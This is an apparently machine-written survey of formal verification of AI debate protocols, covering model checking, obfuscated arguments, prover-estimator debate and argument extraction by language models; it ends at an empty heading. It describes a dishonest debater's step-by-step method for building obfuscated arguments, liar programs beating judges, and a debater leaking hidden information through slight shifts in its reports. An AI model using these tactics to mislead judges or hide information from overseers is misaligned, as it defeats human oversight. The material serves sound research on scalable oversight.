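Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this form in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, where a protocol consists of three programs, one for each honest debater and one for the judge. If the claim is true, the judge must accept it with probability at least c, whatever opponent honest Alice faces. If the claim is false, the judge may accept it with probability at most s, whatever opponent honest Bob faces. The definition requires c to be above ½ and s to be below ½.

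The Lean version follows the same pattern. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) defines a debate as a function of the number of steps and three players, alice, bob and the verifier vera. At each step alice supplies a probability, and bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, vera decides the debate. Because the players are inputs to the function, one can fix the honest strategy for one player and leave the opponent's strategy open.

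Checking a named strategy is often easier than searching for one. If h needs no memory, the modeller can delete all of Alice's moves that h doesn't choose and check ⟨⟨⟩⟩F win_A, which means every remaining play ends in a win for her. In the example with three engineers, h is "report the true votes". In the four worlds where the claim is true, this leaves 4 initial states, 4 reports and 12 endings, and Alice wins in all 12. For Bob, k could be "choose the first engineer whose vote Alice got wrong". In the other four worlds, Bob then wins in all 16 remaining endings.

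A proof that h wins doesn't mean that a debater will use it, because other strategies may also win. A formula that specifies only winning can't distinguish between them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this problem in the doubly-efficient protocol, where Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. She can shift her reports slightly without affecting who wins, in a direction that depends on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues conclude that overseers should evaluate what a transcript conveys as well as whether the verdict is correct.

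### A verdict for every ending

The backward algorithm starts from the finished debates, so we have to specify who won each one. For the engineers, that means supplying 96 verdicts, along with whether the claim is true in each of the eight worlds. This is easy because the game covers every combination of votes, and a one-line rule gives the verdict for each ending. The result shows that the rules work, but not whether most engineers approved the actual bridge. To find that out from the model, we would have to pick the initial state that matches their real votes, which we could only do if we already knew the answer.

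Larger debates have the same problem. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also determines the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this until the range contains a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

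For numbers of up to 64 bits, the debate takes about 64 rounds and one primality test. A model checker that works backwards from a table of verdicts would need the test result for each of 2⁶⁴ numbers (about 18 quintillion), which is already enough to count the primes directly.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid building the table, but it would still have to answer the question being debated. If a protocol is complete and sound, deciding whether Alice can force a win on a given question is the same as deciding whether her claim is true. Debates with polynomially many rounds can settle every problem in PSPACE, so a program that could determine the winner of any such debate would have to solve all of those problems.

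A judge in a live debate has to settle only the debate that takes place, which is much easier than a model checker's job of accounting for every possible debate. In one protocol from the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters argue about the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and three of Alice's values, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit with 2²⁰ gates (about a million). A model checker has to account for every list of values Alice could write, and there are 2 to the power 2²⁰ of them, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

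#### The handwritten digits

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits shows how quickly the number of verdicts grows, even when the judge is a computer program. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the judge, an image classifier, sees six of them, which can be chosen in about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways. This is an upper limit, because the debaters could reveal only pixels that weren't completely black. An image with 150 such pixels would still have about 14 billion possible endings, more than a human judge could ever rule on. At a million verdicts per second, a computer would need about four hours for that image, and four and a half years for 10,000 images like it, the size of the standard test set.

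Irving and colleagues used search programs to play the game instead. Before each move, a program explored 10,000 continuations and chose the move it had explored most.

The honest player won 88.9% of games against a committed liar, while the judge was 59.4% accurate on random pixels. That win rate is only a measurement, since either program may have missed a winning move in any game. Noise in the search also affected the result, because the liar got credit for the most successful of nine possible lies, which rewards lucky runs. Averaging three runs for each lie raised the honest player's win rate from 87.7% to 88.9%.

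The results also fit the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey describe. These are the honest player's win rates with six pixels:

| Rule for the liar | Honest player moves first | Liar moves first |
|---|---|---|
| commits to one wrong digit | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| may change the lie during the game | 67.4% | 81.5% |

The order of play makes a difference of 14 percentage points without the commitment rule and only 3 points with it. The liar also wins much more often without the rule.

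The liar did best by claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that the ban on black pixels caused this. An honest debater could disprove an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules don't allow it. A model checker could test this explanation on smaller images. A 5 × 5 grid has only 177,100 possible sets of six revealed pixels, so one could run the classifier on all of them and determine exactly who can force a win with and without the ban.

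## Debaters with limited computing power

In the game about the three engineers, Bob can force a win whenever Alice's claim is false, because he knows how each engineer voted. Under ATL, he could still force a win if working out the votes took a billion years of computing, because a strategy in ATL is any function from histories to moves, however hard it is to compute. The 2026 definition of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

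Factoring shows how much a debater's computing power can matter. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number n is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes of about equal size. The smaller prime lies between 2 and √n. Alice divides this range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob picks a half, Alice divides it again, and after about 1,024 rounds only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it divides n.

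The formula ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F win_B is true in this game, because some function always picks the half with the factor. But anyone with a fast program for that function could use it to factor n, and nobody has published a feasible way to factor such numbers. Bob can run a fast primality test, so he knows that n has a factor and that Alice is wrong about one of the halves, but he can't tell which half.

### Obfuscated arguments

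Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates with human debaters and judges. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, even though both know that the conclusion is wrong.

They doubt that the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the dishonest argument looks so different from an honest one. Their debates about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The method is roughly:

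1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be wrong.
2. Pick a related statement that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the statement is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat this many times.

If the answer is wrong and the statements are independent, ten of them will all be true only about one time in a thousand. So the liar almost certainly has some false premises to build on, without knowing which they are.

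Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano give examples that had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any of many steps could undermine the whole argument. A dishonest opponent can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and an honest debater can say no more than that about an obfuscated argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks is correct.

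Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this if the argument is short enough, or if its conclusion is wrong only when many steps are wrong. In terms of complexity theory, debaters limited to polynomial time can settle only problems in MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is the class of problems for which a randomised algorithm can check a written proof in polynomial time, and researchers believe it is much smaller than PSPACE.

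### When Bob cannot see the votes

The same gap appears in the 136-state game if we hide the votes from Bob. Suppose he knows that most of the engineers refused, but not which ones. He now needs a uniform strategy, which responds to each report in the same way whatever the true votes are. If Alice reports 110, she could be wrong about the second engineer (if the true votes are 100) or the first (if they are 010). Neither choice works in both cases, so Bob has no uniform strategy that is sure to win.

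A model checker may still report that he can win if the modeller uses objective ability, which counts lucky guesses. If the true votes are 100, one successful uniform strategy is "choose an engineer whom Alice lists as approving, but never the first". A similar strategy exists for every other world where the claim is false, so soundness holds under objective ability. Soundness fails under subjective ability, which is the correct result.

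Bob can also choose at random among the engineers Alice lists as approving. Her safest lie changes only one vote, and he catches it half the time. No other strategy guarantees him a better chance, so a probabilistic version of the soundness formula holds for thresholds up to 0.5.

His chances get much worse in larger arguments. Suppose there are 99 sub-claims and Alice asserts that exactly 50 are true. A single error among the 50 makes her majority claim false, and if he picks one of them at random, he has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

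### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form that a person could check. The basic protocol is:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument.
2. Bob points to a step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict how a person would judge any single step, so Bob can find an error by reading through the argument. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions however large T is.

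Human raters don't always agree, so the main protocol in the 2023 paper uses probabilities. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and gives a probability of ¾ that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to ¾.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore requires that if every probability shifts by at most some small amount, the final result shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and at most 2/5 if it is false. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises the honest side's chance of winning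 to about 98%.

The main drawback is the length of the written argument. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system may have learned shortcuts that are much quicker than any explanation a person could check. Suppose it reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has a million steps.

Recursion saves work, but it brings obfuscated arguments back after a single level. Alice writes down her own 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she justifies only that one, for a total of 2,000. However, she can include 1,000 answers that neither debater is able to evaluate, one of which is wrong, and Bob then has to check all of them.

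The post also considers a way for Bob to expose the bluff. He secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, about the product's factors. If she pretends to know them, he can prove her wrong because he knows them himself. Bob must be able to create a hard problem together with its solution, which he can do for factoring but not for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where creating a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one.

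### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion but gives Bob an easier task. Instead of finding the flaw, he estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Each round has four steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
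4. That sub-claim becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the current claim is true. Alice gains points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction. In earlier rounds, she can gain points if Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims don't fit the probability he gave for the claim they support.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of n into ten ranges and falsely claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one range does and that each is equally likely, so he gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

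0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 90% is too high also gives an average of zero. To do better, she would need to know something about where the factor is.

The protocol must also protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose n is prime, but Bob claims that one of the ten ranges contains a factor. He can give the same probabilities as before, each only 0.1 away from the truth. If every sub-claim again splits into ten, the error Alice can point to shrinks tenfold at each level.

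To compensate, the protocol multiplies the stakes by a number ρ each round. This works if the argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, ρ is 4 for a majority claim with two thirds of the sub-claims in its favour, and 10 for a claim that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true.

With d levels, an honest Alice who knows the answers and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. So if she is right 80% of the time, he can hold her to about 80% of the honest reward. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a true claim that has only unstable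 arguments, but it doesn't reward Alice for using unstable arguments to defend false claims.

The limit is an average over many questions, so Alice might still succeed with a wrong answer on a particular one. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob's strategy. Its procedure starts with uniform probabilities and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, but each correction requires the true answers. According to the paper, this procedure "cannot be run". The theorem goes further than an ATL check because it shows that Bob has a strategy that takes little computing power to use, but training would still have to find that strategy.

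The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 revision fixes this by using the overall probability of each sub-claim instead of its probability given the other sub-claims.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but didn't solve the examples from 2020. The stability condition rules out arguments where errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed that the paper shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. He added that the two debaters need similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

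### Penalising fragile arguments

The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues handles the same class of problems but gives Bob a strategy he can compute. Alice reports which of her sub-claims are true, and loses if Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues with that one.

Suppose Alice claims that a majority of sub-claims are true and reports that two thirds are. If her claim is false, at most half are really true. So at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the sub-claims are false ones that she reported as true. Bob picks at random from the two thirds, so his chance of picking a false one is at least:

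(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Other kinds of argument may need unequal probabilities. To find them, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. If reversing a set of Alice's answers would overturn her conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that satisfies this condition is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ, the number that measures stability. Bob can compute the weights by linear programming, then pick each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

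| What Alice claims | What she reports as true | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | at least 2/3 |
| most of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | at least 1/2 |
| most of 99 | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| most of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| all of 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

For example, with 66 of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and 66/17 is about 3.9. Under the strict rule for the engineers, Alice loses if she reports only two approvals. This rule corresponds to a limit on ρ of at least 1.5 but below 2.

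#### Several levels of sub-claims

The same reasoning works at every level. If Alice is defending a false claim, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn her conclusion, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false claim one level down. After d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is at least:

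(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d)

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice has a 1/64 chance of losing a debate over a false claim. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she is wrong, and 293 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. By comparison, if each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom.

Bob uses only Alice's report and the rule for combining her answers, so he doesn't need to know whether any of the sub-claims are true. His strategy is therefore uniform, and hiding the flaw from him doesn't help Alice. But an honest Alice has to find an argument with low sensitivity and correctly answer all the sub-claims in it.

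#### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound on the number of human judgements. It applies to a true claim with a tree of sub-claims whose sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, where all the questions at the bottom are different. The checker may see the whole tree and get help from an honest Bob, but it can ask the judge only m questions.

From the definition of sensitivity, one can show that there is a way to draw a random set of bottom-level answers with two properties:

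- Reversing all the answers in the set makes the main claim false.
- Each answer belongs to the set with probability at most ρ^(−d).

On average, at most m · ρ^(−d) of the checker's questions fall in the random set. So there must be some particular set that the checker touches with at most this probability. If we reverse the answers in that set, the claim becomes false, but the checker can notice only if it asks about one of them. To accept the true claim at least 90% of the time and the false one at most 10% of the time, it needs:

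m ≥ 0.8 · ρ^d

For ρ = 4 and three levels, that means at least 52 questions. Repeating the protocol achieves the same reliability with 147. The lower bound assumes that the judge is a black box that can only answer questions. A protocol could need fewer questions if it had access to the judge's inner workings, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater, partly because they doubt that two AI systems would have equal abilities and that one would be truthful. One of their methods requires the conclusion to stay the same if a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong, a condition closely related to low sensitivity. If a conclusion needs every answer to be right, the verifier may have to check them all, so fragile arguments remain difficult even without a second debater.

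### The order of the quantifiers

In doubly-efficient debate and in the protocol by Li and colleagues, honest Bob has one strategy that works against every Alice. In prover-estimator debate, he has a strategy for each Alice. If we write "succeeds" for meeting the protocol's guarantee, the two forms of soundness are:

∃ feasible y ∀x: Bob succeeds with y against x

∀ feasible x ∃ feasible y: Bob succeeds with y against x

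With limited computing power, determinacy no longer makes the two orders equivalent, because the strategy that beats every opponent may not be feasible.

Hidden votes have a similar effect. Suppose that exactly one engineer approved the bridge, Bob can't see which one, and Alice always adds one false approval. She has one of two habits:

| True votes | She adds the next engineer | She adds the previous engineer |
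|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 101 |
| 010 | 011 | 110 |
| 001 | 101 | 011 |

From a report of 110, Bob can infer that the second approval is false if he knows that she adds the next engineer, or that the first is false if he knows that she adds the previous one. He can therefore always win if he knows which habit she has, but no single strategy is sure to beat both. If he chooses at random between the two reported approvals, he wins half the time against each habit.

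This matters for training because if Bob has learned to beat one of Alice's strategies, he may fail when she switches to another. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, to keep him close to his best response. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when one honest strategy works against every opposing strategy.

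### Checking only short strategies

Strategy logic can express either order of quantifiers, but its variables range over all strategies, including infeasible ones. Natural ATL (NatATL) is meant to exclude strategies that are too complicated. In NatATL, a strategy is a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this move", and the player follows the first rule that applies. The formula ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩^{≤k}F win_B means that Bob has a winning strategy whose conditions have a total length of at most k.

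For strategies without memory, checking a NatATL formula takes polynomial time if k is fixed, but the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with k. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, report that an existing tool took about 0.8 seconds on a game with 6 states and five minutes on one with 12, and timed out on one with 14.

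They instead have a language model propose a strategy and a model checker test it. If the strategy fails, the language model can try again with feedback from the checker. This method gave the right outcome in 92% of 1,411 test games and took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 states.

Any strategy that passes the check is certain to win, but the search can fail even when a short winning strategy exists. Aruta and colleagues use plain ATL to settle some of the cases where the search fails. If the ATL formula is false, no strategy of any length wins. If it is true, a short winning strategy may or may not exist.

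The length of a rule is an imperfect measure of how hard it is to follow. In the factoring game, Bob can win with the very short rule "if the lower half contains a factor, choose it; otherwise choose the upper half". NatATL would allow this rule if the model had a proposition for "the lower half contains a factor". To exclude it, the modeller has to limit the conditions to facts that Bob can determine with little computation, such as what Alice has reported.

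### Proof and model checking

Analyzing a single finite game can't show whether a strategy runs in polynomial or exponential time, because Bob could look up each move in a finite table. Claims about efficiency concern how running time grows as problems get larger, so they need a proof that covers every size.

The Lean proof in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* does this for the protocol that uses probabilities. It covers computations of any length that satisfy the condition on K, and bounds how many questions each player asks about human judgement. However, it counts only these questions as time and doesn't cover memory use.

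The proof also models the judge as an oracle. The judge's answers can vary at random, but the proof defines their probabilities as correct. The honest debaters can also consult the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not settle what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions or the debaters can predict the judge only approximately. Holland and colleagues point out that even a proof that the verdict is correct does not constrain everything a transcript conveys.

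A result that a model checker verifies for three engineers may not hold for 99. But a counterexample, such as Alice reporting 110 when the votes are 100, could save someone from trying to prove in general a rule that fails. The first version of prover-estimator debate had a mistake in its pen-and-paper proof, and checking small cases with rounded probabilities might have revealed it earlier.

Model checking is also good for testing a strategy that a proof provides. In the game with hidden votes, one can build Bob's random choice into the model, so that only Alice has decisions left. Bob's choice depends only on her report, so the checker no longer has to search for a uniform strategy. Working backwards through the 136 states then shows that Alice's best chance of escaping is one half if one engineer approved and zero if none did. This agrees with the bound of 1/ρ for a report with two approvals.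 If the numbers disagreed, either the model or the proof would have to contain a mistake.

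## Building a finite model of language-model debaters

In the game about the three engineers, Alice chooses between at most four reports. A language model writes a message as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and messages of 500 tokens, the number of possible messages is:

100,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁵⁰⁰

A debate of six messages has 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, while the largest games in recent tests of ATL checkers had a few million states. A modeller therefore has to group many messages into a single move, such as "cite the inspection report". A win in the resulting abstract game is useful only if it carries over to the real debate.

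### When a win carries over

Suppose a checker finds a winning strategy for the honest debater in the abstract game. To use it in a real debate, she would repeat these steps:

1. Look up the move that the strategy makes in the current abstract state.
2. Write a message that makes this move.
3. Read the opponent's reply and find the abstract move that represents it.
4. Update the abstract state.

Step 2 fails if no real message makes the move, for example if the strategy is to show a repair record that doesn't exist. Step 3 fails if the opponent's reply fits none of the abstract moves. If neither step ever fails, and the judge sides with her wherever the abstract game is labeled "win", she also wins the real debate.

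The formal version of this condition is an alternating simulation. For a debate with turns, it is a relation R that pairs abstract states with real ones, including the two initial states. Whenever R pairs q with r:

- The same propositions, such as "win" and "lied", are true in q and r.
- If it is the honest side's turn, then for every abstract move from q to q′ there is a real move from r to some r′ that R pairs with q′.
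- If it is the opponent's turn, then for every real move from r to r′ there is an abstract move from q to some q′ that R pairs with r′.

*Alternating Refinement Relations*, the 1998 paper that introduced the idea, shows that a computer can test for such a relation between two finite games in polynomial time. The algorithm starts with all pairs of states that have the same labels and deletes pairs that violate a condition until no violations remain. The remaining pairs form the largest such relation. A largest one exists because the union of two alternating simulations is also an alternating simulation, as *A Simpler Alternative* (2022) points out. But here one of the two games has 10²⁵⁰⁰ moves per turn, so the modeller can't run the algorithm and has to argue that the conditions hold in some other way.

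It can help to build the model in stages. *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (2024) proves that, in turn-based games, two simulations in a row combine into one. A modeller could first relate transcripts to argument graphs, and then relate those graphs to a smaller game.

The 1998 paper also characterised which formulas carry over. According to *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, they are the formulas about what a fixed coalition can enforce, with "not" applied only to basic propositions. So "Alice can force a win" carries over, but "Alice can't force a win" doesn't, because she may have a real argument that the modeller left out. The effect of a modelling error therefore depends on whose moves it concerns:

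| Error in the abstract game | Can a reported win for the honest side be wrong? |
|---|---|
| It leaves out a move the honest side has | no |
| It includes a move the honest side doesn't have | yes |
| It leaves out a move the opponent has | yes |
| It includes a move the opponent doesn't have | no |

Checking two models can give a reliable "no" as well. A cautious model gives the honest debater only the moves she certainly has, and gives her opponent every move he might have. A generous model does the reverse. If she can win the cautious game, she can win the real one, and if she can't win the generous game, she can't win the real one. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) treats this kind of abstraction as a special case of an ATL with more than two truth values. It translates the problem back into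 ordinary model checking, and the computation required grows only linearly with the number of truth values.

### One missing attack

Suppose a transcript contains four arguments:

- a: The bridge can carry the truck.
- b: A sensor recorded the deck sagging last week.
- c: That sensor is faulty, because it has also reported frost in July.
- d: The manufacturer tested the sensor last week and found no fault.

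The real attacks are b on a, c on b, and d on c. The modeller includes all four arguments but misses the attack from d on c. The grounded extension then contains the wrong arguments:

- In the model: ∅ → {c, d} → {a, c, d}
- In reality: ∅ → {d} → {b, d}

The checker reports that the proponent can defend a by answering b with c. This is correct for the model, where nothing attacks c. In the real debate, the opponent replies with d and the proponent has no reply. The model violates the third condition in only one place, and the checker's output doesn't show the violation.

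This requires very accurate modelling. If the honest side's arguments face ten real attacks, and a program has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it finds all ten only about 60% of the time.

### Extracting the graph from text

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) turns debate transcripts into graphs of attacks and supports. A language model from an earlier study first marks which parts of the text are arguments. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, then gives each pair of arguments probabilities for "attack", "support" and "unrelated". The program records an attack if its probability is above one half.

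Alfano and colleagues tried this on ten debates they had created, with an average of 324 words and 9.9 arguments. The model that marks the arguments has an F1 score of 0.92 against human annotators. F1 combines how many arguments a model misses with how many it wrongly adds, and 1 is perfect. They didn't score the attacks against human labels, although the attacks decide who wins the game.

They did compare their method with simply asking the same language model for the relations. Their method classified 46% of all pairs of arguments as attacks, and the simpler one classified 33%. For a debate with ten arguments, that is about 21 attacks with their method and 15 with the simpler one. In a debate about a carbon tax, the simpler method also recorded three attacks by a speaker called Arthur on his own arguments. Either player may use any attack in the game by Jha and colleagues, so Arthur's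 opponent could answer his point about economic reality with Arthur's own point about household costs.

In the method by Alfano and colleagues, an argument can attack only earlier arguments. If the opponent mentions the manufacturer's test before the proponent calls the sensor faulty, this rule omits d's attack on c. A transcript also contains only the replies the debaters made, but a winning strategy has to work against every reply the opponent could have made.

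The extractor's probabilities could help decide which attacks to include in the cautious and generous models. Suppose it gives the attacks from b and c probabilities close to 100%, but gives the attack from d only 40%. The usual rule drops the attack from d. A cautious model that allows the opponent every attack above 5% keeps it, and the answer changes from "yes" to "unknown". The cutoff would need testing, since a language model can give wrong answers with high confidence.

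#### Checking the extracted graph

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested whether a language model can find errors in argument graphs. They took 112 graphs of three to ten nodes, drawn from short texts by human annotators, and inserted defects such as duplicate identifiers, links to missing nodes and circular support. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught between 96% and 100% of each type of defect in at least one of three attempts. However, it also reported errors in 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its answer changed between identical requests for 6.2% of them. One mistake was treating a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. An ordinary program finds all the inserted defects in about a millisecond per graph.

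These defects do not include missing attacks. The graph of the sensor debate would still be well formed without the attack from d, so the ordinary program would accept it. Bąba and Chudziak rely on language models and, in hard cases, people to check whether a graph matches its text.

They also propose computing the grounded extension and flagging any graph whose main claim is defeated or undecided. This makes sense for a text that argues successfully for its own conclusion. For an AI debate it would be biased, because it would flag only the honest side's losses for review and leave mistaken wins in place.

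#### Generating arguments instead

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) use a language model to generate arguments for the graph from each speaker's point of view. The model may add reasons the speakers didn't give, which could supply some of the replies that a transcript lacks.

The method correctly answered 78.4% of 2,186 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one side gained more audience support, from six collections of debates. The language model scored 74.4% when it answered directly, and ArgLLM, an earlier method that also builds argument graphs, scored 64.6%. These figures measure how well the methods predict outcomes, so they don't show how many real attacks the graphs contain.

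Much of the accuracy also comes from outside the graph. The method starts from the answer of a separate decision model, which scores 77.0% by itself. Without that starting point, and with the same simpler scoring as ArgLLM, accuracy drops to 72.4%. The remaining gap of about eight points to ArgLLM probably comes mostly from how the two methods build their graphs.

### Debates with endless new arguments

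A graph built from a transcript has a fixed list of arguments, but a language model can always write another one. *Formal Analysis of Dialogues on Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Maudet, 2015) allows infinitely many arguments. In its model, each player has a private view of which arguments attack which. The players take turns adding attacks to a shared graph, and may attack any argument in it or skip a turn. The private views would suit a cautious model, in which the opponent has more attacks available than the honest side.

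A debate on an infinite graph can still be short. In their example, each argument tᵢ faces two objections, tᵢ₊₁ and uᵢ, and uᵢ has no objections of its own. If the players use only the t's, the debate goes on forever. But if the opponent answers t₁ with u₁, the proponent immediately runs out of moves.

Ordinary ATL can't express the grounded win on such a graph, because the formula has a separate part for each argument and would be infinitely long. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore add variables that range over arguments and call the logic FOA-ATL. For example:

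⟨⟨Pro⟩⟩G ∀x (P(x) → ¬∃y (A(y, x) ∧ P(y)))

Here P is a set of arguments, and A(y, x) means that y attacks x. The formula means that the proponent can keep the shared graph free of attacks between members of P.

#### Replacing an infinite debate with a finite one

Model checking is undecidable for general systems of this kind, and the known decidable cases don't normally include these debates. Belardinelli and colleagues instead look for a simpler, equivalent debate. Two debates are dynamically bisimilar if each can match every move by either player in the other, so that the shared graphs always have the same pattern of attacks. They prove that dynamically bisimilar debates satisfy the same FOA-ATL formulas. If one debate is infinite and the other is finite, a checker can analyse the finite one, and its answer, whether "yes" or "no", also holds for the infinite one.

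An FOA-ATL formula can be true in one debate and false in another even when their full argument graphs have the same local pattern. For example, in one debate two arguments attack each other, and in the other each argument has a new attacker, without end. Every argument in both full graphs has exactly one attacker. But after two attacks in the first debate, every argument in the shared graph has an attacker, while in the second debate the newest argument in the shared graph is always unattacked.

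Belardinelli and colleagues prove that comparing the full graphs is enough under three conditions:

- Both players may make any attack in their private view, provided that its target is already in the shared graph.
- The graphs contain no cycles.
- Every argument has an attacker.

These conditions are very restrictive. A finite graph without cycles always contains an argument that nothing attacks, so only infinite graphs meet the conditions. The result alone therefore can't reduce an infinite debate to a finite one. In the debates it covers, every argument also has an attacker, so there is always a possible reply.

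A more general theorem in the same paper does allow some reductions to finite debates. If the opponent can phrase one unanswerable objection in infinitely many ways, a single argument can stand for all the versions. This no longer works if the proponent has an answer to each version, because after the proponent answers one, the opponent can add another that has no answer in the shared graph yet. The finite model contains only the answered version. To treat rephrased objections as the same, a modeller would have to show that answering one version answers them all, in the judge's view as well.

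### Learning a model from behaviour

Another option is to model what a particular language model writes or does. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a Markov chain, which is a transition system where every step is random and no agent makes a choice. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds one token with the probability that the language model gives it. They then check formulas in PCTL, a probabilistic logic which can express that the text will eventually have some property with at least a given probability.

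To keep the chain small, they include only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping at a maximum number or once their total probability reaches a threshold. All other tokens lead to a single state where the text ends. Their largest chain describes how Mistral-7B continues "The player won because" for five tokens, with at most 15 tokens per step and a threshold of 80%. It has 260,351 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The continuation leaned towards male terms with probability 3.65% and towards female terms with probability 0.3%.

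If the included tokens cover exactly 80% of the probability at each step, they cover only about a third of it after five steps (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true probability of a male-leaning text could therefore be much higher than 3.65%. Coverage shrinks as texts get longer, so even a chain that covered 99.9% of the probability at every step would include only about 61% of it for a 500-token message. The results also depend on the prompt, since replacing "player" with a synonym such as "athlete" or "contestant" changed the probability of male terms considerably.

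#### Asking the language model for moves

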